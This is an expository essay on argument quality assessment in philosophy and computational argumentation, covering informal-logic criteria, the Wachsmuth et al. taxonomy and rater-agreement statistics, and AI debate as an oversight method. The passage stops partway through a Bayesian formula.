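# Argument quality assessment and its use for judging machine-generated arguments

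## Good arguments, persuasive arguments and correct answers

Argument quality assessment is the practice of rating how well an argument meets stated criteria, such as whether its reasons are relevant to the issue and sufficient to support the conclusion. Teachers do it when they mark essays, and philosophers have worked on the criteria since Aristotle. Researchers in computational argumentation, the branch of language technology that finds, sorts and writes arguments by machine, need it for search engines that rank arguments and for software that gives students feedback on their writing. Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024) write in *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* that this work has been held back because researchers mean many different things by quality and readers disagree about whether a given argument has it. They give the example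 of a user on the debate site Kialo who argued against censoring a racial slur in Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn* on the grounds that Twain had captured the essence of everyday midwestern American English. The claim is plainly relevant to the dispute, but whether it is effective may depend a great deal on the reader.

Language models can now argue for almost any answer to almost any question, and the person or program choosing between the answers may have no way to check them. This gives argument quality assessment another use, since they can rate the arguments instead and choose the answer with the best one. How reliably this picks the correct answer depends partly on what "a good argument" means, which philosophers disagree about.

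In logic, an argument is one or more premises, or reasons, offered in support of a conclusion. The step from the premises to the conclusion is the inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* takes an example from a Houston newspaper, which argued that small businesses are important because they provide opportunities for entrepreneurs and create more satisfying jobs than larger companies do. The conclusion comes before the word "because" and the premise comes after it. Speakers often leave premises out. Anyone who accepts the newspaper's argument also assumes that satisfying jobs matter, and a careful rater may have to write that assumption down before judging the argument.

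An argument's quality, persuasiveness and correctness are easy to confuse. *Quality* is how well the argument meets the stated criteria, whether or not its conclusion is true. *Persuasiveness* is how much it changes an audience's views. *Correctness* depends only on whether the conclusion, the answer the speaker defends, is true.

A murder trial can show how an argument may be good, persuasive or correct without being the other two. Allen (1997), in *Should We Assess the Basic Premises of an Argument*, imagines a prosecution case against a man named White. The prosecution says that White's fingerprints were on the weapon, that a hidden camera caught him in the act, and that he voluntarily confessed to the police. All three statements are false, though the jury has good reason to believe them. Suppose, going a little beyond Allen, that White is innocent and that the jurors acquit him because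 they dislike the prosecutor's manner. The prosecution's argument is then good, at least given what the jury has reason to believe, but neither persuasive nor correct. If the prosecutor instead wins a conviction by talking for an hour about how horrible the killing was, the speech is persuasive, but the argument is poor and its conclusion is wrong. A defence lawyer who argues that White must be innocent because he is a Libra has the correct answer, but on grounds that no juror would or should accept.

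How one judges an argument's quality also depends on what one thinks arguments are for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces three views back to ancient times. On the logical view, an argument is an attempt to justify a conclusion, and on the rhetorical view, it is an attempt to persuade. On the dialectical view, it is a move in an exchange between people who disagree, so a rater will want to know whether the speaker has dealt with the other side's objections. In an earlier survey, from 2017, Wachsmuth and colleagues sorted the literature into fifteen dimensions of quality, which do not include correctness. The dimensions follow the same three-way division, with cogency as the logical heading, effectiveness as the rhetorical one and reasonableness as the dialectical one.

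An argument's purpose can even change which premises a speaker may use. A buyer who says she won't pay more than $300 for a lamp has given the seller an acceptable reason to lower the price, even if the threat is empty, because haggling, unlike an inquiry into what is true, allows empty threats.

### Soundness, and a test that asks for less

Classical logicians call an argument deductively valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. "All birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is valid but not sound, because the first premise is false. A sound argument always has a true conclusion, which no weaker standard guarantees.

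Johnson (1998), in *The Problem Of Truth For Theories Of Argument*, reports two common objections to defining a good argument as a sound one. The first is that soundness demands too much, since a good inductive argument makes its conclusion probable but not certain, and so is not valid. The second is that it demands too little, since an argument that assumes its conclusion can still be valid and have true premises. Johnson accepts the first objection but doubts the second, because the stock example ("p, therefore p") doesn't look to him like an argument at all.

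Johnson had helped to build the main alternative. In *Logical Self-Defense*, a textbook of 1977, he and J. Anthony Blair, his colleague at the University of Windsor in Canada, proposed that the premises of a good argument must be acceptable, relevant and sufficient. They were among the founders of informal logic, the study of arguments as people make them in ordinary language, and many later textbooks adopted their test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the criteria:

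- a premise is acceptable when it is true or worth accepting in some other way;
- it is relevant when it gives the conclusion any support at all;
- the premises are sufficient when together they give enough support to warrant accepting the conclusion, whether as true, as likely or only as plausible.

Hitchcock (2014), in *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation*, lists a fallacy for failing each criterion: problematic premise, irrelevant reason and hasty conclusion. Suppose a resident wants the town to close its swimming pool because one child caught a cold there last week. A rater might accept the premise and find it somewhat relevant, but still judge it far from sufficient. Blair himself reconsidered the test after thirty years of criticism from others, and argues in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today* that the criteria still have a place, but in much-modified roles.

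Sufficiency is a weaker requirement than validity. A witness who saw the accused pull the trigger, a ballistics report that traces the bullet to his gun and an email in which he promised to "get" the victim may together be enough to make his guilt likely. But all three could be true of an innocent man if a second gunman had already killed the victim. A rater who accepts support short of proof will therefore sometimes pass an argument with a false conclusion, even if she insists on true premises. The informal test also demands less of the premises, and philosophers have argued mostly about that.

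### Must the premises be true?

Allen uses the definition in a textbook by Pinto, Blair and Parr, according to which a premise is acceptable if and only if it is reasonable to accept it. Acceptability is therefore different from acceptance, because an audience can accept a premise unreasonably. An acceptable premise can also be false. Acceptability depends on what people know, so a premise may be acceptable for Smith but not for Jones, who has read more on the subject, and it may be acceptable for Smith today but not tomorrow.

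The dispute goes back to the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin and his book *Fallacies* (1970). According to course notes on the book from McMaster University, he compared sets of criteria for a good argument. The first requires true premises, the next requires that the arguer know they are true, and the last, which he called dialectical, requires only that people in the discussion accept them. Hamblin argued that truth is not enough. Oranges may well be good for orang-utans because of the dietary supplements they contain, but that argument would rightly have carried no weight between two ancient Romans who had never heard of vitamins. He also argued that truth is not necessary, because in practice people treat an argument as good if it moves from an accepted premise by an accepted kind of step. He called truth and validity "onlookers' concepts". An outsider who steps in to settle a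 dispute has only his own view to go on, according to the passage quoted in *four critical essays on argumentation*.

Johnson objected that the orang-utan example does not test whether truth matters, because the Romans would reject the argument only because they couldn't understand it. A student's comment in McMaster University's *Ralph Johnson*, a set of notes on Johnson's later book, supplies a better example, a medieval argument with the premise that the sun does not revolve around the earth. The premise is true and the audience would have understood it, but they would not have accepted it. With this example, Hamblin's first point, that a true premise can be of no use to the people who hear it, looks safe.

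His other point is harder to settle. In *Logical Self-Defense*, Johnson and Blair had chosen acceptability over truth, although they required premises to be worthy of acceptance, whereas Hamblin required only that they be accepted. They held that an arguer who wants to establish how things are needs true premises, but that calling a premise false criticises an argument's substance, and logicians should assess its logic. By 1998 Johnson had changed his mind, mainly because theorists who reject truth as a requirement still rely on it. He and Blair, for example, had called two premises inconsistent if they could not both be true, and had tested relevance by supposing a premise true and asking how that would affect the conclusion. He found the same reliance on truth in the work of the informal logician Trudy Govier and the Amsterdam school of argumentation theorists. In *Manifest Rationality*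 (2000), he required premises to be true as well as acceptable, relevant and sufficient.

Tindale (2003), in *The Truth about Orangutans*, replied that using the word "true" in this way does not commit anyone to requiring that premises be true. That seems right, because testing relevance involves supposing that a premise is true, which is as easy to do with a false premise as with a true one. Johnson's observation shows that theorists need the concept of truth, but the requirement that premises be true needs a separate argument. Johnson admitted that his case had gaps and that he had not answered the objections. One objection concerns an appeal to help heal the earth that opens by saying every major city greeted January 1998 with parties and fireworks. If Tokyo and Madrid had none, the premise is false, but a rational reader who found the rest of the appeal strong would hardly reject it for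 that reason.

Allen makes a stronger case for requiring premises to be true. If White's fingerprints were not on the weapon, then the claim that they were does nothing to show that he is the killer, however reasonable it was to believe it. Govier has a strong case against this requirement, and Allen (2013) quotes it at length in *Trudy Govier and Premise Adequacy*. Past scientists reasoned from beliefs that we now think false, but it would be unreasonable to say that none of them ever gave a cogent argument.

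Allen resolves this by allowing two senses of "good argument". An argument is good *for an audience* if the audience can reasonably accept the premises and think them properly connected to the conclusion, and the inference is in fact valid or inductively strong. It is good in the logical sense if the inference is valid or inductively strong and the premises are true. The case against White was good for the jury but bad in the logical sense. Even after the falsehoods come to light, it is still true that the argument was good for the jury at the time. This seems the most sensible resolution, since each party was describing something real.

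Anyone who hopes to use argument quality in place of knowledge must choose whether good arguments need true premises or only acceptable ones, and both options have problems. If the premises must be true, a rater has to check them, which she may be unable to do. If they need only be acceptable, she can rely on what she already knows, but a good argument may then have a false conclusion. Two arguments can even have acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises and reach contradictory conclusions, which is impossible for two sound arguments. Johnson credits Hamblin with seeing that good arguments can exist on both sides of a question. Raters in computational argumentation score acceptability rather than truth, so an argument with a false premise can still score well on that criterion.

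### Debate before a judge who cannot check

The choice matters in practice because of debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Quanta Magazine describes it in *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*. Two models argue for different answers to the same question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which answer is correct. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's mistakes. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer, possibly the wrong one, and the judge hears no opponent. Any difference in how often the judge is right gives some idea of what the opponent contributes.

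In one experiment at the AI company Anthropic, the debaters had seen excerpts from a science-fiction story and the judge had not. A judge in this position can't look up the answer, and the arguments are most, and sometimes all, of what she has to go on. She therefore relies on criteria of argument quality, such as whether the debaters' reasons bear on the question, whether either debater has contradicted himself or left an objection unanswered, and whether one seems to know the story better. She is trying to find the correct answer, while the debaters are trying to win by persuading her.

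Irving has asked in what way the debaters know more than the judge. With the story, they have more information. On other questions, the judge has all the information but lacks the skill to use it. The Monty Hall problem is a convenient example because it is short, has a known answer and fools many people.

A contestant on a game show faces three closed doors, with a car behind one and a goat behind each of the others. She picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, then always opens another door that hides a goat and offers her the chance to switch to the last door. Should she switch?

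One debater says that switching wins two times in three:

> The contestant's first pick is the car in one game out of three. The host can open a losing door whether or not she picked the car, so opening one does not change how often her first pick is right. In the other two games, the car is behind the other closed door, so switching wins.

The other says that the odds are even:

> Once the host has opened a losing door, two doors are still closed and the car is behind one of them. Nothing the contestant has seen favours either door. When nothing favours one of two possibilities over the other, they are equally likely, so switching gains her nothing.

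The first debater is correct. The second goes wrong in the middle sentence, because the host had to avoid the car, so which door he left closed is evidence about where the car is. A judge who misses this will find little to criticize, since the premises are relevant and would be more than sufficient if they were all true. If the debater had left out the middle sentence, the argument would contain the same mistake, but every stated premise would be true, and a sharp rater would object that the premises were not sufficient.

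Whether the false premise is acceptable depends on the judge. Govier's textbook, as Allen quotes it, defines a premise as acceptable for people who can believe it without violating any standard of evidence or plausibility. A mathematician can't do that here, because she can refute the premise from the rules of the game, but someone new to the problem arguably can. If so, the judge who most needs a reliable rating is the one who rates the wrong argument highest.

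## The fifteen dimensions of Wachsmuth et al. and how far raters agree on them

To measure how reliable ratings of argument quality are, researchers need several people to apply the same criteria to the same arguments. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) provided such criteria and ratings in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*. They wanted a common vocabulary for language technology, where some researchers scored essays for "argument strength" and others scored forum posts for "persuasiveness" or "convincingness". It was hard to say how these qualities differed. Argument strength, for instance, had been defined by how many readers an essay would persuade.

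### From a survey to a taxonomy

The group surveyed theories of argument from Aristotle onwards and noted how much text each quality applies to, from a single premise up to a whole debate. They chose cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness as the main dimensions because each was the dominant quality in its own literature, and placed the narrower qualities that theorists broadly accept under these three. In the lecture slides *Assessment of the Quality of Argumentation*, Wachsmuth (2019) adds that they preferred general terms to specific ones and merged different names for the same idea. For example, they used "global acceptability" for what some theorists call intersubjective acceptability.

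Wachsmuth et al. left out several familiar terms. They omitted strength because its definition is unclear, since some theorists call an argument strong if it persuades people and others if it ought to. They also omitted convincingness, which in one tradition means persuading all reasonable beings, something other theorists had doubted is possible or necessary. Wachsmuth et al. replaced truth with acceptability, as the informal logicians had in their test, because it is often unclear whether a premise is true.

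| Group | Dimension | What it asks of an argument |
|---|---|---|
| | **Overall quality** | That it is good in total |
| Logical | **Cogency** | Its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient |
| | Local acceptability | Each premise is rationally worthy of being believed |
| | Local relevance | Each premise counts for or against the conclusion |
| | Local sufficiency | The premises together make it rational to draw the conclusion |
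| Rhetorical | **Effectiveness** | It persuades the target audience, or confirms the audience's agreement |
| | Credibility | It makes the author worthy of belief |
| | Emotional appeal | It creates emotions that open the audience to the author's arguments |
| | Clarity | Its language is correct, mostly unambiguous, no more complex than necessary and on the issue |
| | Appropriateness | Its language suits the issue and supports credibility and emotion |
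| | Arrangement | It presents the issue, the arguments and the conclusion in the right order |
| Dialectical | **Reasonableness** | It helps enough to resolve the issue, in a way the audience can accept |
| | Global acceptability | The audience accepts that the arguments deserve consideration, and how the author puts them |
| | Global relevance | It helps people to reach a final conclusion on the issue |
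| | Global sufficiency | It adequately rebuts the objections one can anticipate |

The local dimensions concern the step from premises to conclusion, and the global ones concern the wider dispute. Wachsmuth and colleagues give the example of someone who argues that everybody, including murderers, has an inalienable right to life, and that executions violate it. The premise bears on the conclusion, so its local relevance is high. A reader who thinks the dispute depends on whether executions deter murder may find that the argument does little to settle it and so score its global relevance lower. Its global sufficiency is low for any reader, because it answers no objections.

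The three groups overlap by design. A cogent argument has a better chance of persuading people, and both cogency and effectiveness contribute to reasonableness.

### Where consistency went

Consistency is not one of the fifteen dimensions. Wachsmuth et al. found it in T. Edward Damer's textbook *Attacking Faulty Reasoning*, as part of a quality called well-formedness. A well-formed argument is "intrinsically consistent", does not assume what it sets out to prove and uses a valid rule of inference. The group left well-formedness out of the taxonomy because it "merely refines the acceptability part of cogency". It therefore seems that a rater who spots a contradiction should lower the score for local acceptability.

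Contradictions between premises fit awkwardly under local acceptability, which concerns one premise at a time. Suppose a candidate for the town council says that the town has no money left this year, and then that it can pay for a new stadium this year out of its savings. A voter who knows nothing about the budget could reasonably believe either claim alone, but not both. She might lower the score for cogency as a whole, for credibility because the candidate has given her a reason not to trust him, or for global acceptability if she thinks the audience would object to an argument presented this way. The definitions don't specify which score to lower, so two raters who notice the same contradiction may record it under different dimensions.

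### Three experts and 304 arguments

Wachsmuth and colleagues tested their taxonomy on 320 short texts from an online debate portal, ten for each side of sixteen issues, such as whether to ban plastic water bottles. Crowd workers, who are paid online for short tasks, had already compared the arguments in an earlier study, and the group chose the five most convincing on each side and a sample of the rest. Three members of the group then scored every text on all fifteen dimensions, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The results cover the 304 texts that all three considered to be arguments.

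Counting how often raters give the same score can be a misleading measure of agreement. On global sufficiency, all three experts agreed on 44.7% of the arguments, more often than on any other dimension. However, the majority score was 1 for 231 of the 304 arguments, because few debate-portal authors answer any objections. Raters who give mostly 1s will often agree even if they pay little attention.

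Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this. It is

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

where D<sub>o</sub> is the disagreement observed and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement one would expect if the same scores had landed on the arguments at random. Alpha is 1 when the raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce, and negative when they do worse than that.

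Suppose two raters score ten arguments and use only the scores 1 and 2. They both give 1 to six arguments, both give 2 to two arguments, and disagree on the other two, so D<sub>o</sub> is 2/10, or 0.2. Together they give fourteen 1s and six 2s. The probability that two scores drawn at random from these twenty will differ is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.442, or about 0.55.

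Now suppose they both give 1 to eight arguments and disagree about the other two. They still agree on eight out of ten, but the twenty scores are now eighteen 1s and two 2s, and two scores drawn at random have only about a 0.189 probability of differing. Alpha drops to about −0.06. A three-point scale works the same way, except that a 1 against a 3 counts as a larger disagreement than a 1 against a 2.

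In a pilot, seven of the authors scored twenty comments and agreed little, with alpha no higher than 0.22 on any dimension. They discussed the results and rewrote the guidelines before three of them scored the main set. In the table below, alpha is for the two raters who agreed most, and the last column gives each dimension's correlation with overall quality, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation.

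| Dimension | Alpha, closest pair | All three agree | Correlation with overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall quality** | 0.51 | 44.1% | – |
| **Cogency** | 0.44 | 40.1% | 0.84 |
| Local acceptability | 0.46 | 27.0% | 0.66 |
| Local relevance | 0.47 | 32.6% | 0.61 |
| Local sufficiency | 0.44 | 37.2% | 0.74 |
| **Effectiveness** | 0.45 | 42.1% | 0.81 |
| Credibility | 0.37 | 37.8% | 0.52 |
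| Emotional appeal | 0.26 | 42.8% | 0.30 |
| Clarity | 0.35 | 29.3% | 0.45 |
| Appropriateness | 0.36 | 17.4% | 0.42 |
| Arrangement | 0.39 | 26.6% | 0.59 |
| **Reasonableness** | 0.50 | 41.4% | 0.86 |
| Global acceptability | 0.44 | 31.6% | 0.71 |
| Global relevance | 0.42 | 21.7% | 0.70 |
| Global sufficiency | 0.27 | 44.7% | 0.68 |

Alpha ranges from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. Even at the top of the range, the two experts disagreed about half as much as they would have by chance. Later papers often quote this range without mentioning that it excludes the expert who agreed least with the others. The released corpus, *Dagstuhl-15512-ArgQuality* (2017), contains every rater's scores, so others can repeat the calculation with all three. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) did so in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* and got 0.44 for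 overall quality and for reasonableness, 0.37 for cogency and 0.31 for effectiveness.

Wachsmuth and colleagues also find it reassuring that at least two of the three experts gave the same score to between 87.5% and 98% of the arguments, depending on the dimension. But much of this agreement could arise by chance. If three people score at random on a three-point scale, all three scores will differ in only 6 of the 27 possible combinations, so at least two people will match 78% of the time. They will match even more often if one score is much more common than the others.

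The experts' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness. Emotional appeal correlated least with the overall scores, but that figure is hard to interpret because 235 arguments made no strong appeal either way and got the middle score. The high correlations may have arisen because the experts based their overall scores on the parts, or because they formed a general impression of each argument and scored the parts to match. Wachsmuth and colleagues leave the question of cause and effect to later work.

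Two of the water-bottle arguments each got a majority score of 3 for overall quality, so those scores alone cannot be used to choose between them. One supports a ban because bottles pollute the land and are needed only in emergencies such as Hurricane Katrina. The other opposes a ban because it would hurt the economy and compostable bottles are coming onto the market. The first argument also claims that the water is "only filtered tap water", which is false of bottled spring water, yet its majority score for local acceptability was 3. The three experts scored the first argument's effectiveness 3, 1 and 2.

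### Lay reasons and lay ratings

Many researchers doubted that a scheme drawn from argumentation theory would fit arguments by ordinary people. It seemed easier to show readers two arguments and ask which was more convincing. Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych had done this with crowd workers and had also asked for reasons, without giving guidelines. They drew up seventeen common reasons from the answers, and crowd workers then applied these to more than 9,000 pairs. In *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, a companion paper to the taxonomy, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) used 736 pairs in which the experts had scored both arguments to check whether the experts had also given higher scores to the argument the crowd preferred.

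They measured the match with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the expert scores always agree with the crowd's preference and 0 if they agree and disagree equally often. Across all 736 pairs, tau was 0.64 for overall quality, higher than for any other dimension. It was 0.50 for credibility and 0.38 for emotional appeal. People who had never seen the taxonomy therefore tended to prefer the arguments that the experts had rated highly.

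Many of the individual reasons also matched the expected dimension. When crowd workers rejected an argument as abusive, the experts' scores for global acceptability always agreed (tau 1.00). For arguments they called unclear, tau with clarity was 0.91. These figures somewhat overstate how well the taxonomy fits, because the calculation could use only the pairs to which someone had attached the reason, which inflates tau more when there are fewer pairs. "Off-topic" had ten pairs, and its tau was 0.95 with both local and global relevance, so the comparison gives no evidence that people can tell the two apart.

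The experts' credibility scores may not show whether an argument's evidence is credible. Crowd workers' complaints that an argument had no credible evidence correlated less with the experts' scores for credibility (tau = 0.52) than with those for reasonableness (tau = 0.73). One explanation is that the crowd was judging the evidence, whereas the credibility dimension concerns the argument's author.

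The companion paper also tested whether lay people could apply the dimensions. 102 crowd workers scored the same 304 arguments, with ten ratings per argument, and Wachsmuth and colleagues compared the average rating with the experts' average. Alpha was 0.54 for appropriateness and global acceptability and 0.43 for overall quality, but 0.27 for cogency, 0.18 for local sufficiency and 0.13 for effectiveness. For global sufficiency it was −0.17, worse than chance. The crowd therefore agreed poorly with the experts on whether the premises support the conclusion and whether the author has dealt with objections, which are among the things a debate judge most needs to know.

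The paper nevertheless concludes that the crowd did almost as well as the experts. That comparison is too generous, because it compares agreement between two averages with agreement between individuals, and averaging ten scores removes much of the individual variation. Romberg and colleagues calculated alpha among the individual crowd workers and got 0.14 for overall quality, against 0.44 for the experts. The averages were also unstable. When Wachsmuth and colleagues split the ten ratings into two groups of five, agreement with the experts on cogency was 0.38 for one group and 0.05 for the other. They concluded that five ratings per argument are too few and that ten might be enough.

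### A larger corpus with fewer scores

Wachsmuth and colleagues had called for a simpler task, and researchers from the writing-software company Grammarly and elsewhere took up the suggestion. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (Ng, Lauscher and colleagues, 2020) presents GAQCorpus, a collection of 5,285 arguments. About 2,100 come from debate forums, about as many from the question-and-answer site Yahoo! Answers, and 1,100 are restaurant reviews from Yelp. For the reviews, the researchers treated the star rating as the conclusion and the text as the support for it.

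Four linguists tested successive versions of the task and found the finer dimensions hard to tell apart. In the final version, raters give only four scores, for overall quality and the three main dimensions, on a five-point scale. The eleven sub-dimensions still appear on the screen as questions, such as "Does the argument address and adequately rebut counterarguments?", which raters read but do not have to answer.

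The changes seem to have helped. Ng and colleagues had a new crowd rate 200 of the original debate-portal arguments, and its average scores agreed with those of the 2017 experts at 0.55 for overall quality, 0.46 for cogency, and 0.48 for both effectiveness and reasonableness. The earlier crowd had managed 0.43, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.33. (Ng and colleagues print different figures for the earlier crowd's effectiveness and reasonableness, but the new crowd comes out ahead either way.)

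On the new material, alpha between the average expert and average crowd scores varied with the source. It was between 0.42 and 0.53 for Yahoo! Answers, just over 0.3 for restaurant reviews, and between 0.11 and 0.21 for the debate forums. Ng and colleagues suggest that the forum posts are more complex than the original debate-portal texts, which often consist of a single sentence. If so, agreement falls as arguments become more like those a judge would hear in a real debate.

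The crowd also barely distinguished the dimensions. On the debate posts, the correlations between its four scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.96, so using all four added little to using one. The linguists' scores were more distinct. Replacing the dimensions with one simple question would not necessarily improve agreement. A group at IBM had asked crowd workers whether they would recommend an argument to a friend for use in a speech, and the raters' average kappa, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.12.

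### Length

If experts agree only moderately, it helps to know what they are responding to. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth and Werner (2020) tested how well a program could predict the experts' scores from the text alone, with no knowledge of the topic. They used the 304 arguments and eight types of feature, including vocabulary, style, spelling and readability, signs of evidence such as links, and signs of subjectivity such as pronouns and emojis. To keep the program from learning what experts thought about a given issue, they trained it on fifteen issues and tested it on the sixteenth, repeating this for each issue.

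The baseline gave every argument the average score from the training set. For overall quality, it was off by 0.45 points on average, while the program with all eight types of feature was off by 0.37. The program beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin on every dimension except local relevance, clarity, credibility and emotional appeal.

Length features (counts of characters, words, sentences and the like, and the ratios between them) were the strongest type overall. For overall quality, a program that used only length was off by 0.36, slightly less than the program that used every type of feature. Length was also the best single type for reasonableness, though signs of subjectivity did a little better for cogency and local relevance. Removing length from the full set made almost no difference, presumably because features such as vocabulary and style carry much of the same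 information.

Longer arguments may be better, since an author needs room to give evidence and answer objections, and nobody can score well on global sufficiency in one short sentence. But raters may also be mistaking length for substance, and Wachsmuth and Werner say that the correlation puts the validity of the scores in question. Their study cannot distinguish these explanations, but an experiment that padded arguments without adding reasons could.

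The same pattern appears in GAQCorpus, where all the texts are between 70 and 200 words long. In *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020) found a correlation of 0.42 between the length of a debate post and its score for overall quality. Predictions from an older method with many hand-made features correlated with the scores at 0.43. Predictions from the best version of BERT, an early language model that they trained on the scores, correlated at 0.56, so the scores reflect something in the text beyond its length.

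Wachsmuth and Werner also measured how far the program and each expert were from the majority score. This comparison favours the experts, since their own scores help determine the majority. Even so, one expert was further from the majority than the program was on five dimensions, including appropriateness and global relevance. Another was much closer than the program on most dimensions. A project's scores can therefore depend too much on which expert it recruits.

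### Error or perspective

Romberg and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between raters reflects different assessments that may all be valid, rather than a fault to be reduced with better guidelines or more raters. They write that averaging scores or taking a majority vote discards real information and can exclude minority views altogether. Under this "perspectivist" approach, researchers should keep every rater's scores, record who the raters are, and train models to predict the spread of opinion instead of one number.

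Of the 103 argument quality datasets they surveyed, only 24 include each rater's individual scores, and only five had raters chosen to balance characteristics such as gender or political ideology. For three datasets, the researchers excluded raters who disagreed with the others, which tends to raise the measured agreement whether or not the scores improve.

Discussions among the GAQCorpus linguists include some good examples for the perspectivists. One forum post seems to defend censorship on the grounds that, without it, people might challenge the beliefs of "Our Leader". One linguist read the post literally and gave it 1 out of 5 for effectiveness. Another read it as ironic mockery of the government and gave it 5. The linguists also disagreed about arguments on whether Batman is better than Superman. Some lowered their scores because the topic was trivial, while others raised theirs because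 it is hard to write a serious argument about it.

People can also agree on every fact but weigh the facts differently. Wachsmuth's slides use an example from the rhetoric scholar Christian Kock, in which a couple is deciding whether to buy a Chesterfield armchair that is comfortable and cosy but also ugly and expensive. Someone who cares mainly about comfort will find the argument from comfort more relevant than someone short of money will, and neither is wrong.

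Romberg and colleagues also tested whether one group's scores can stand in for another's. Besides the experts and the crowd workers, students with no background in the field had rated the 304 arguments. For overall quality, alpha among the students was 0.23, lower than among the experts and higher than among the crowd workers. With all three groups pooled, it was 0.12. A model that perfectly predicted the students' average scores for overall quality would differ from the experts' averages by 0.69 points on a scale from 1 to 3. Wachsmuth and Werner's baseline, which ignored the text and gave every argument the same score, was off by only 0.45. A difference in strictness may explain part of the students' gap, but not all of it, because their average scores were almost uncorrelated with the experts'. The crowd workers' average scores broadly followed the experts'.

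None of this shows how much of the disagreement is legitimate. Careless raters and raters with different values both produce a low alpha, and Romberg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the two. They do find it telling that even the experts who designed the taxonomy agreed only moderately. That is some evidence of subjectivity, but vague definitions would also lower agreement, and the experts' pilot suggests that the definitions were partly responsible. Having people score the same argument twice, some weeks apart, would help, since a rater who contradicts her own earlier score has probably not changed her values in the meantime.

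A single score hides whether the raters agreed. One expert thought the argument for banning water bottles highly effective and another thought it hardly effective at all, yet it got a 2 for effectiveness, the same score as an argument that all three experts found middling. Effectiveness depends on the audience by definition, so the perspectivists' remedy is clearly right here, and a score should come with the spread of opinion and a description of the raters.

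The case for treating disagreement as a difference in perspective is less convincing for local sufficiency, which asks whether it is rational to draw the conclusion. A rater who accepts that the two closed doors in the Monty Hall problem must be equally likely has made a mistake about probability, rather than offered a perspective that deserves a place in the data. Because the mistake is common, recording the spread of opinion would preserve it, and averaging over more raters would not remove it.

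## Relevance

A premise can be true and on topic but still give no reason to accept the conclusion. For example, someone might argue that airlines should ban peanuts because peanuts are legumes rather than nuts. The premise is true, but it has no bearing on whether airlines should ban them.

### Local and global relevance

In the taxonomy of Wachsmuth and colleagues, a premise is locally relevant if it contributes to accepting or rejecting the argument's conclusion, and an argument is globally relevant if it helps resolve the issue. A premise that counts against the conclusion is therefore locally relevant too, so a rater who takes "relevant" to mean "supportive" will score it too low.

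The definition of local relevance doesn't cover how to rate a false premise. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues filled this gap in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024), when they rewrote the guidelines for students new to the field. Under their version, raters judge whether the reasons, "assuming they are true", explain why one could accept the conclusion. A false premise can therefore get full marks for relevance, whereas a rater who didn't assume it was true might mark it down twice, once for acceptability and once for relevance. For example, the claim that White's fingerprints were on the murder weapon is false, but it is still relevant to his guilt because, if true, it would be evidence against him. In the 2017 ratings, all three experts gave the top score for local relevance to the argument that called bottled water "only filtered tap water".

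Relevance also differs from being on topic. Feger, Steimann and Meter, in *Structure or Content?*, compare four answers to the question of why airlines should ban peanuts. All four are about peanuts on planes, but they rank "a passenger can have a life-threatening reaction without eating a peanut" as the most relevant and "banning peanuts on certain flights is not enough" as the least. Conversely, "passengers can't leave the cabin if they fall ill" mentions neither peanuts nor bans but is clearly relevant. The research group Webis (2020) scores topical relevance separately from logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality in its corpus of 1,271 arguments.

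Sufficiency is much harder to achieve than relevance. Of the 304 arguments in the 2017 corpus, 124 had a majority score of 3 for local relevance, but only 13 did for local sufficiency. The lowest score, 1, went to 25 arguments for relevance and 172 for sufficiency. Most of the debate-portal writers gave relevant reasons for their conclusions, but not enough of them.

Raters find it harder to separate local from global relevance. Ivanova and Gubelmann (2025), in *The Shift from Logic to Dialectic in Argumentation Theory*, counted how often each of the three experts had given an argument the same score for both. The rates were 82.5%, 65.3% and 45.9%. Pairing the majority scores for the two dimensions at random would give about 39% matches, so the expert with the highest rate seems hardly to have distinguished the two.

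Ivanova and Gubelmann suspect that the experts, who saw each argument in isolation, had to imagine the dispute it belonged to. They recommend rating dialectical qualities only when the raters know the audience and the context. This seems right for global relevance, since raters can't tell whether an argument helps to settle a dispute unless they know what the dispute depends on. A debate judge can assess this better than the experts could, because she has the question and usually both sides' arguments.

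Local relevance can also depend on the audience. Ivanova and Gubelmann give the example of an orange with an "organic" sticker. Most shoppers would take the sticker as a reason to think the orange is organic, but someone who distrusts the whole food industry might consider it irrelevant. Probability theory can make this kind of disagreement precise.

### Relevance as a ratio of probabilities

Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, set out a Bayesian theory of argument strength, in which probabilities represent degrees of belief and Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising them in light of evidence. Godden and Zenker (2016), in *A probabilistic analysis of argument cogency*, apply this approach to acceptability, relevance and sufficiency, and note that a premise could count as relevant if it raises the probability of the conclusion.

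Let C be the conclusion and R the premise. P(R | C) is the probability that the premise is true if the conclusion is true, and P(R | not C) is the probability that the premise is true if the conclusion is false. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(C | R) / P(not C | R) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(R | C) / P(R | not C)]

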